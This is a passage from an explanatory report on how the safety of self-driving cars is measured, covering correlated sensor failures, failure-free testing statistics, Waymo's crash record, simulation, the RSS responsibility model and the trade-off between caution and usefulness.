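Attacks also do not fit a limit on failures per hour. An object left at the roadside can affect every passing car that runs the same software, so a fleet might go years without a joint failure and then all fail at one spot in one afternoon.

### What records of joint failures could show

The most useful evidence would be a shared record of when two channels missed the same thing, how long each miss lasted, the conditions and the cause. It would also need the total hours driven. Companies would have to log each channel's results separately, before any voting or fusion.

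Logging disagreements between channels is easier but not sufficient. If the channels were independent, an engineer could estimate the share of objects that both missed by multiplying the share that only the first found by the share that only the second found, then dividing by the share that both found. For objects within 10 m in the nuScenes data, this gives 10.4% × 13.5% / 70.9%, or 2.0%. The true share, based on human labels, was 5.2%. The estimate is too low because it assumes the independence that the engineer is trying to test.

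Finding joint misses therefore requires another source of information. The car's own later detections can sometimes provide it. If both channels first report a stopped lorry at 60 m, software can use the recording to establish that both missed it at 120 m. For objects the car never detects, engineers need human labels, roadside sensors or recordings from other vehicles.

A large fleet could already narrow the range of answers. Waymo's nearly 200 million autonomous miles amount to about 10 million hours at an average of 20 mph. If a fleet with separate channels drove that far and each channel failed once in 100,000 hours, each would fail about 100 times. Any two channels would share about 16 of those failures if their correlation were 0.16, and almost certainly none if c were 1.8. A record with no shared failures would show with 95% confidence that c is below about 3,000. That limit is far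 above 1.7, but it would rule out the worst possibilities that the nuScenes data leave open.

Whether the sensors fail independently matters less if the target is only to match human drivers, at one dangerous error per 50,000 hours. Engineers could then test the whole voting system on about 150,000 hours of representative recordings. If it made no dangerous errors, they could be 95% confident, without knowing c, that it met the target.

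## Can rare and unfamiliar failures be measured?

The figure of 150,000 hours comes from a rule for tests that end without a failure. If a car fails at an average rate of p per hour, its chance of driving N hours without failing is about e^(−pN). This chance drops to 5% when pN reaches 3, so after N hours with no failures, engineers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/N. Showing that the rate is below one failure in 50,000 hours takes 150,000 hours without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a billion, Mobileye's 2017 target, takes 3 billion. If the car fails once during the test, the limit rises to 4.7/N.

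Waymo's driverless cars had covered 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. At an average of 20 mph, that is about 14 million hours, or less than 0.5% of 3 billion hours.

A car that fails too often can easily pass a shorter test. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car that fails once in 100 million hours, ten times their target rate. They prove that such a car has at least a 14% chance of completing a 100-million-hour test without a failure. The actual probability is about 37%.

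### Software that keeps changing

The same paper argues that changing even one line of the planner's code creates a new system for testing purposes, so the count of failure-free hours restarts at zero.

The argument's logic is hard to fault. Waymo's cars began to drive around stopped school buses after its August 2025 software release, and no number of miles driven before the release could have revealed this. But most updates leave most of the driving unchanged, so the old miles must still be some evidence of the new software's safety, though it is hard to decide how much.

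One approach is to assume a learning curve. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) uses the Crow-AMSAA model, in which the failure rate changes as a power of the total mileage. If the rate halved the last time the mileage grew tenfold, the model predicts that it will halve again over the next tenfold increase. A release that makes the car worse in one respect breaks this pattern, and the model can't predict when that will happen.

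### Labelled images for testing perception

To test perception directly, engineers need recordings in which someone has labelled what was really on the road. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that direct evidence of better-than-human perception would take between 1.5 trillion and 23,000 trillion labelled images. Their calculation starts from Germany's 2019 rate of one road death per 250 million kilometres, and the rest of it depends on five choices.

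| Choice | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Distance driven per death that a human driver causes | 250 million km | 2.5 billion km |
| Distance between labelled images | 10 m | 1 m |
| Multiplier for statistical confidence | 3 (95% confidence) | 9.2 (99.99%) |
| How much safer than a human the car must be | 10 times | 100 times |
| Perception's share of the acceptable risk | One half | One tenth |
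| **Labelled images needed** | **1.5 trillion** | **23,000 trillion** |

The researchers call four of these choices at least partly ad hoc, which explains why the high estimate is 15,000 times the low one. Even the low estimate is impractical. If each image took five minutes to label and labellers were paid the German minimum wage of 2019, the labelling would cost €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output that year.

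A less demanding goal needs far fewer images. Counting injuries instead of deaths divides the low estimate by about 127, to 12 billion images, and requiring the car only to match human drivers then reduces it to 1.2 billion. Automatic labelling would also cut the cost, but the labelling network may miss the same objects as the network being tested.

Gottschalk and colleagues reject skipping quiet stretches of road, although this would further reduce labelling, because some fatal crashes involving driver-assistance systems began in scenes that a human would have considered harmless.

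### What Waymo's miles show

Ordinary crashes are common enough to count. Waymo compares its crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance. The counts below are calculated from its published reductions, and the intervals are calculated from those counts, treating the human rate as exact.

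| Crashes involving | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The reduction in injury crashes has been steady. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's researchers found an 80% lower rate after only 7.1 million miles. For serious injuries, a second peer-reviewed paper found an 85% reduction after 56.7 million miles, though Waymo (2025) cautioned that this rested on a small number of events. The latest estimate still does, and three more serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%.

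These results also depend on the choice of human baseline. Waymo uses police-reported crashes from the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It then raises the human injury rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. In September 2026, Waymo announced that at least 841 people had avoided injury, assuming one injured person per prevented crash. Without the correction, that number would be about 510. Waymo does not apply the correction to its figures for airbags and serious injuries.

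The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has checked the record independently. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the crash reports that operators filed between 2021 and 2024 and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports an 81% reduction for injury crashes alone, which is very close to Waymo's own figure.

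The two sources agree less well city by city. In San Francisco, IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. These figures count different kinds of crashes, but the human baselines probably explain part of the gap too. IIHS used human crash rates for the whole urban area, while Waymo gave more weight to busy neighbourhoods, which raises the human crash rate it compares against.

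Human crash averages also include drunk drivers and old cars. Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for them alone. Insurance claims do allow a comparison with newer cars. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and 92% fewer than drivers in general.

Robotaxis also complicate injury comparisons because they often have nobody inside to injure. Jang found that 28% of the more serious driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of human ones. Among crashes of occupied driverless cars, the share was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the difference. These shares measure how harmful crashes are once they happen, not how often they happen. Waymo's airbags deploy even when the car is empty, and airbag crashes also fell by 82%.

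Waymo's figures also combine every software release since the driverless service began. Quartz (2026) reports more than 220 million miles up to March, so the fleet drove about 50 million between April and June. A release that stayed in service for six weeks would cover perhaps 25 million. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 94 injury crashes and Waymo about 17, so engineers would notice within weeks if a release lost most of Waymo's advantage over human drivers. But human drivers would have only about five serious crashes. Even if the release had none, engineers could be 95% confident only that its serious-crash rate was at least 43% below that of human drivers.

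Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to support a claim about deaths, and it doesn't make one. It counts deaths together with serious injuries and says it needs more miles to analyse them separately. At Germany's rate, human drivers would average 1.7 deaths over the distance Waymo has driven, so a fleet with the same death rate would have a 17% chance of recording none. Showing a lower rate with 95% confidence would take about 470 million miles without a death, or about 740 million with one. Germany's rate includes motorways and is only a rough guide to American city streets, but a better figure would not change the conclusion much.

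The record therefore supports the claim that Waymo's service has had far fewer injury crashes, including serious ones, than human drivers on similar city streets. The claim does not extend to other companies, because most publish no mileage, or to roads unlike the mapped urban streets where Waymo collected its data.

### Why crash rates do not isolate perception

A car's crash rate depends on its planner, its brakes, the remote staff who advise it and other drivers, as well as on its perception. Suppose one car has a dangerous miss every 1,000 hours and follows others closely, so one miss in 100 leads to a crash. A second car has a dangerous miss every 100 hours but keeps further back, so only one miss in 1,000 leads to a crash. Both crash once in 100,000 hours, although the second car has ten times as many dangerous misses. If its operator then shortens the following distance to save time,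 it will crash more often even though its perception has not changed.

Rear-end crashes provide some evidence that driverless cars detect other vehicles well in ordinary traffic. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often. Jang compares the mix of crash types across all operators, which doesn't require mileage data. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times they were hit from behind. For human drivers, the ratio is one to one. A car that often failed to detect the vehicle ahead would probably not do this well.

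Many of Waymo's known perception and planning failures do not appear in its crash comparison. Its cars passed stopped school buses in 2025, but the company reported no collisions in those incidents. The comparison also leaves out freeways, where its cars drove into construction zones. A low crash rate on city streets therefore does not contradict California's decision to bar the same cars from freeways.

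### The long tail

Engineers call the large number of individually rare hazards the *long tail*. Suppose a car has ten common hazards that each cause one failure per million miles, and 10,000 rare ones that each cause one failure per billion miles. Each group causes 10 failures per million miles.

In the first 100 million miles, engineers encounter every common hazard about 100 times and about 950 of the rare ones. If they fix everything they have seen, the failure rate falls from 20 to about 9 per million miles. In the next 100 million miles they find another 860 rare hazards, but fixing those lowers the rate only to 8.2. Cutting the rate from 9 to 4.5 takes about 700 million miles beyond the first 100 million.

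This example assumes that every fix works, and NHTSA is still reviewing whether Waymo's school-bus fix worked. It also assumes that each fix removes only one hazard. Some fixes address more than one, such as Uber's change after the Tempe crash, which helps with any object that confuses the classifier.

Engineers can estimate how often unseen hazards will cause failures without knowing what those hazards are. The method, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed in connection with wartime codebreaking, divides the number of hazards that have appeared exactly once by the miles driven. If many hazards have appeared only once, many more probably remain unseen. In the example, about 905 hazards would have appeared once after 100 million miles, or 9.05 per million miles, which matches the rate at which unseen hazards will cause failures.

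To estimate how often unseen hazards will cause failures, the fleet must detect its failures, including harmless ones, and roads must stay much the same. The estimate also depends on how engineers classify the failures. If they count all construction zone incidents as one hazard, few hazards will have appeared only once and there will seem to be few rare hazards, whereas if they count each layout of cones separately, almost every hazard will look new. The estimate doesn't measure how serious the failures will be.

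### Alarms for unfamiliar things

A car could handle some rare cases by recognizing that something is unfamiliar and slowing down. But false alarms would be a serious problem because the objects that should trigger an alarm are so rare. Suppose a car passes 1,000 objects an hour, and one in 100,000 is unfamiliar in a way that matters. An alarm that misses 5% of those objects and goes off for 1% of familiar ones will sound about ten times an hour, and only about one alarm in 1,000 will be real.

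The monitor that Marques and colleagues tested missed about one unsafe path in ten and flagged about half of the safe ones, so even a false alarm rate of 1% would be a large improvement. Its error rates are only a rough guide to what a novelty alarm could achieve, because it detects dangerous paths rather than unfamiliar objects.

Measuring an alarm's miss rate takes relatively few examples. If the alarm catches all of 59 unfamiliar objects, engineers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of objects like those. Finding a representative sample is harder. A common method is to leave one category, such as animals, out of the training data and then test the alarm on it. The result provides little evidence about other unfamiliar objects, such as a person in a carnival costume, and no statistical formula can correct for a sample that leaves out the objects the car will meet.

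### What simulation adds

Simulators can produce test miles at low cost and create dangerous situations without endangering anyone. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulated traffic environment used to test the planner of Autoware Universe, an open-source self-driving system, in about 6,000 runs. The planner crashed once every 240 miles on average, compared with once every 540,000 miles for human drivers. It received a perfect description of the road, so perception errors caused none of these crashes.

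Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware Universe in simulation and on a physical track at the University of Michigan. The system demonstrated 6 of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about once every 330 miles. The tests also uncovered unsafe situations that nobody had known about.

Such a high crash rate takes only a few thousand miles to measure. For a car as safe as a human driver, engineers can save time by making rare situations common in the simulator and giving each resulting crash less weight. Suppose pedestrians step out from between parked cars once per 100,000 miles on real roads and once per 100 miles in the simulator. Each crash then counts as a thousandth of one, so 50 crashes in a million simulated miles become an estimate of 0.05 per million real miles. If pedestrians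 really step out five times as often as the engineers believe, the true rate is five times the estimate. Scenes generated by a trained model can include combinations that nobody scripted, but engineers still need to know how often those combinations occur on real roads.

Mobileye objected that a simulator validated for an old planner may be inaccurate for a new one. Testing perception also requires realistic simulated sensor data. Engineers can check its realism by recreating recorded drives in the simulator and comparing a detector's errors on the real and simulated versions. This works well for common errors. But if the simulated miss rate for an unusual trailer is one in a million, confirming that the real rate is no higher takes about 3 million real sightings, so the simulator doesn't reduce the amount of real-world testing needed.

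Simulation is much more useful for finding failures than for showing that none remain. A single simulated crash can point engineers to a fault, which they can then try to reproduce on a track, but the absence of further crashes in simulation does not prove that the car is safe.

Simulation has also provided some early evidence about deaths. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging for the kinds of mistakes that people make, but a set of human crashes cannot include those that only software would cause, such as Uber's crash in Tempe.

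## Can a car allow for its uncertainty and still be useful?

A car can allow for errors that nobody has measured by driving more slowly and keeping further away from everything. Wider margins cover more errors, but they also make the car brake needlessly and hold up traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want a safety model to be both *sound* and *useful*. It is sound if people would agree that the car is not responsible whenever that is the model's result, and useful if a car can follow it in normal traffic. Either goal is easy to meet alone, since a model is sound if the self-driving car is always to blame under it, and useful if the car never is.

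### The hidden child

The same paper shows how hard it is to meet both goals on a residential street lined with parked cars. A child might run out between two of them at 10 km/h, and the car might not detect the child until the child's path is only 0.3 m ahead. To stop within that distance, a car with braking of 4 m/s² and a response time of 0.5 s could drive no faster than about 0.5 m/s. It would take more than 15 minutes to drive down a 500 m street.

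Moving 5 m away from the parked cars does not help, because RSS also requires enough room for the child to stop. According to the paper, a running child needs about 15 m. Its own values for acceleration and braking give only about 5.2 m, but that is still more than the 5 m available.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this "too defensive" and change the definition of responsibility. On a residential road, a car is not responsible for hitting a pedestrian who was hidden if it meets two conditions:

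- After the pedestrian appears, the car does not accelerate, and it brakes at a or harder once the response time ρ has passed.
- Between that moment and the collision, the car's average speed is lower than the pedestrian's.

A car passing at a sideways distance x from the hidden spot can always meet both conditions if its speed stays below

v = a(−ρ + √(ρ² + 2x/a))

This is the speed from which the car can stop within a distance x. The child has to run at least x to reach the car's path. If the car hits the child before it stops, the child has travelled farther than the car in the same time, and so was faster on average.

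The table uses the same braking and response time as before. The last column gives the speed at which a child could reach the car's path before the car stops.

| Sideways distance | Permitted speed | Child could be hit if running faster than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1.5 m/s (5 km/h) | 1.2 m/s |
| 2 m | 2.5 m/s (9 km/h) | 1.8 m/s |
| 5 m | 4.6 m/s (17 km/h) | 3.0 m/s |

The guarantee still holds because its meaning has changed. The original rule required the car to be able to stop before reaching the child's path, but the new one leaves a collision possible. A child who starts 2 m from the car's path and runs at 10 km/h reaches it in 0.72 seconds. By then the car has travelled 1.7 m and slowed only to 1.6 m/s, so it hits a child who appeared about 1.7 m ahead. The car is not responsible for this collision under the new rule, so the theorem still holds.

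A collision at walking pace is much less dangerous than one at 30 km/h, so the rule would still protect children better than ordinary driving does. The paper's other justification is that, by common sense, a pedestrian who was moving faster than the car is to blame. This is hard to accept when the pedestrian is a small child chasing a ball. The rule is also fairly restrictive, because few residential streets leave 5 m between a passing car and the parked ones.

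RSS treats hidden vehicles in a similar way. When a car edges out of a parking lot into a street with a 30 km/h limit, it may assume that nobody is approaching at more than, say, 60 km/h. If someone is driving faster than that and the cars collide, RSS holds that driver alone responsible. Without such an assumption, the car could never pull out of a blind exit.

### Ice, slopes and worst cases

A car's grip on the road is also uncertain, and it affects every safe distance. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined how accounting for this uncertainty affects RSS. Intel, then Mobileye's parent company, funded the work.

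Braking force cannot exceed the friction coefficient multiplied by the force that presses the car onto the road. A slope reduces that force, and on the way down gravity also pulls the car forward. In a bend, the tyres use some of their grip to turn, so less is left for braking. On a level road with a friction coefficient of 0.8, a car can brake at about 7.8 m/s². With a coefficient of 0.1, which is plausible for ice, it can brake at about 1 m/s² on a level road and cannot slow down at all on a 10% downhill slope.

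A car that always assumed it was on ice would keep too far back to be useful in summer. Koopman and colleagues calculated the RSS following distance for two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with the rear car on ice and the front car on a good surface, and got more than 500 m. On a dry road, with the rear car braking at 6 m/s² and the front car at 8 m/s², the same formula gives about 32 m. A lane could carry about 2,400 cars an hour at the dry-road distance, but fewer than 180 at 500 m.

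Even a very large gap can be too small if the road surface changes during braking. In one of the paper's examples, a car starts down into a steep valley on dry pavement, well behind another car. Halfway down, it hits ice and slides to the bottom, unable to stop. The lead car has already slid through the valley and partway up the far side. It then slides back and hits the following car at the bottom. The gap looked ample, but it was calculated on the assumption that the following car could brake.

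In a less exotic example, two cars are driving in one snowy lane. The front car brakes on cleared tyre tracks, while the rear car is slightly to one side with its wheels on ice. Suppose the rear car is keeping the 32 m gap and loses its grip one second after it starts to brake, so that it slows at only 1 m/s². Even if its sensors measured the front car perfectly, it then needs about 175 m more to stop than the formula allowed.

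The researchers also found that the original formula can give too small a gap when the rear car has the better brakes. Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 m/s, and the front car can brake at 4 m/s² while the rear car brakes at 8 m/s². The formula gives a safe distance of zero, because the rear car would stop well short of the front car's stopping point. But the rear car is still accelerating when the front car starts to brake, and would hit it unless the gap between them was at least about 2.4 m. The paper adds a term to the formula to cover this case.

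Koopman and colleagues divide driving conditions into many narrow sets, such as flat dry road or hills with patches of ice, to avoid using one worst case everywhere. Engineers prove a safe distance for the worst case within each set, and the car switches between sets as conditions change. It might switch early, for example before a bridge in near-freezing weather. It could also brake gently occasionally to check its grip.

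This makes the proofs usable, but the uncertainty now lies in choosing the right set. If a car selects "dry" on ice it can't detect, its proof is valid but doesn't apply to the road it is on. The researchers acknowledge this and argue that the choice is easier to manage than uncertainty in every term of the formula. They leave the mathematics of switching between sets to future work.

### What safety layers cost in simulation

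Two older simulation studies measured the drawbacks of extra caution. In *SafetyNet* (2021), Vitelli, Chang and colleagues at Toyota's self-driving division trained a planner on 300 hours of human driving and added a layer of rules to check each path for collisions, traffic violations and physically impossible manoeuvres. If a path failed, the layer replaced it with the most similar one that passed. The table gives events per 1,000 simulated miles.

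| Event | Planner alone | With the safety layer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 91.5 | 4.6 | −95% |
| Close call | 74.5 | 45.0 | −40% |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 | −92% |
| Passive behaviour | 213.9 | 277.0 | +29.5% |

An event counted as "passive" if the car had fallen behind the human driver in the original recording and was travelling more than 5 m/s slower. The paper calls the increase in these events a "necessary trade-off". It looks like a good one, with 87 fewer collisions and a smoother ride for 63 more passive events.

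But the planner on its own crashed every 11 miles, so the safety layer had many collisions to prevent. With a much better planner, it would prevent far fewer and might delay the car almost as often. The simulation also treated the recorded output of the perception system as the truth, so it measured how much checking a planner hinders the car, not how much allowing for perception errors would. In more than 150 miles of supervised driving in San Francisco, the safety layer was in control 7.9% of the time.

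Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues (2023), in *The Safety Shell*, simulated perception errors. Their design gives a car two or three channels, each with its own perception and planner, and each channel checks the others' paths for danger. If one channel finds the current path dangerous, the car waits until the last moment it can still intervene safely, which gives the current channel time to correct itself. If the danger remains, the car switches to another channel's path, and it makes an emergency stop only if no channel has a safe one.

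The researchers compared this with several other designs at speeds from 29 to 90 km/h. In the simplest, a second perception system triggers an emergency stop. In their version of RSS, two additional perception systems can restrict what the planner does, but there is no second planner. "Finished" means the car reached its goal in a reasonable time.

| Error | Emergency stop | RSS design | Safety Shell, two channels | Safety Shell, three channels |
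|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel misses an object | 0% crashed, 0% finished | 0% crashed, 50% finished | 0% crashed, 100% finished | 0% crashed, 100% finished |
| Two channels miss the same object | 100% crashed | 0% crashed, 50% finished | 100% crashed | 0% crashed, 100% finished |
| A channel reports a pedestrian who does not exist | 0% finished | 0% finished | 100% finished | 100% finished |
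| Peak braking for that pedestrian | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 0.2 m/s² | 0.2 m/s² |

Given a false report of a pedestrian in its lane, the RSS design braked at 8 m/s² and never finished the test. The Safety Shell hardly braked, presumably because the channel that reported the pedestrian could also plan a way around. Much of the usefulness that caution took away in these tests was lost because the car had only one response to a warning. Adding a second planner avoided that loss, much as replanning did in *Synergistic Simplex*.

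Hanselaar and colleagues tested their own design on scenarios they wrote themselves, and every channel predicted other road users' movements perfectly except where they inserted errors. Three complete channels are also expensive. The result in the second row depends on the third channel not making the same mistake, and engineers have so far been unable to demonstrate that kind of independence.

### Phantom braking and blocked ambulances

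On real roads, one visible effect of false alarms is *phantom braking*, in which a car slows for no apparent reason. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reported that NHTSA began investigating this in 695,000 Teslas in 2022 and closed the case on 2 July 2026, citing low demonstrated hazard. Tesla had released a software update in early 2022. According to TMTPost's *美国结束了针对69.5万辆特斯拉汽车因意外制动问题而展开的2022年调查* (2026), reports fell from 300 when the case opened to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 so far in 2026. NHTSA also found that the slowing did not bring following vehicles close enough to cause a crash.

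These figures suggest that better software can make false alarms much rarer, although owners may also have gotten used to them and stopped reporting them. The figures do not show that Tesla's perception improved overall, because the software may also be missing more real objects. These cars also had drivers, who could press the accelerator when the car slowed for no reason.

A driverless car that stops when it is unsure may stay there until someone moves it. On 8 July 2026, NHTSA published a letter warning developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders. Some had driven into active emergency scenes, while others had blocked ambulances and firefighters or failed to recognize flares, smoke and traffic cones, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). The regulator rejected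 the excuse that such scenes are rare "edge cases" and asked for solutions by the end of July, according to The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*.

These incidents expose a weakness in the formal models, because RSS and most of the backup systems based on it treat a stationary car as safe, and RSS never requires a car to get out of the way. A stationary car that blocks an ambulance endangers the patient inside. Wider margins might keep some cars out of emergency scenes, but they would leave others stopped in front of fire engines. A car that correctly interprets the scene can avoid both mistakes.

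Companies also make caution less disruptive by having people help from a distance. Markey (2026), a US senator, wrote to NHTSA that companies rely on remote operators when a car meets a difficult or uncertain situation, and that their standards for these operators vary widely. With remote help, a car can stop in an uncertain situation and then continue its journey, as long as an operator responds quickly.

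Crash statistics leave out most of these problems, such as an ambulance delayed by a robotaxi. In *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, Maxwell (2026) summarizes a CNN investigation that contrasted Waymo's low rate of serious crashes with disrupted emergency responses and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

### Better perception or an agreed risk

Many engineers expect the conflict to fade as perception improves, since a car that makes smaller errors needs smaller margins. How much this helps depends on how much of the margin is there to allow for perception error. In the earlier example of two cars at 30 m/s, PURSS added only about 7 m to the 79 m safe gap to allow for a 2 m/s error in the front car's speed.

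Most of the 79 m comes from assuming that the rear car might brake at only 4 m/s². If the car could establish that it had enough grip to brake at 6 m/s², the gap would shrink to 39 m. In this case, measuring the road surface can shorten the gap far more than measuring the other car's speed more precisely.

Better perception helps less when a child is hidden from view. If faster sensing and computing cut the response time from 0.5 to 0.1 seconds, the permitted speed at 2 m would rise from 9 to 13 km/h. The car would still have to allow for children it cannot detect, or accept some risk.

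Koopman and colleagues propose adjusting the car's speed to the likelihood that a child will run out, to avoid gridlock beside every row of parked cars. The risk is low in the middle of the night, higher when children are nearby, and very high just after a ball has rolled into the road.

Somebody still has to decide how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth, because the answer can't be proved mathematically. Slowing from 30 to 10 km/h along a 500 m street adds two minutes. Suppose a child runs out dangerously close to a car once in 10 million trips at night and once in 100,000 after school. Slowing down on every trip would add 38 years of travel time per such child at night, but only 139 days after school. Most people would probably slow down after school and not at night.

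Like Mobileye, Koopman and colleagues want public authorities involved, and they also call on standards bodies to help find the balance. For now, companies make most of these choices themselves. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) reports that the federal government is loosening its rules for driverless cars while rebuking their operators, and that there are no uniform safety standards.

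States have begun to set some limits. Texas will require licences and emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). California will fine companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). Thirty minutes is far too long for a patient in an ambulance, but the limit is public, so people can argue about it and change it.

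Speed limits near schools are a much older choice of this kind, and they reduce the danger to hidden children without better sensing. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA (2026) opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed these limits. The petition is based on three videos and reports no crashes, and the agency has not yet decided whether to investigate further.
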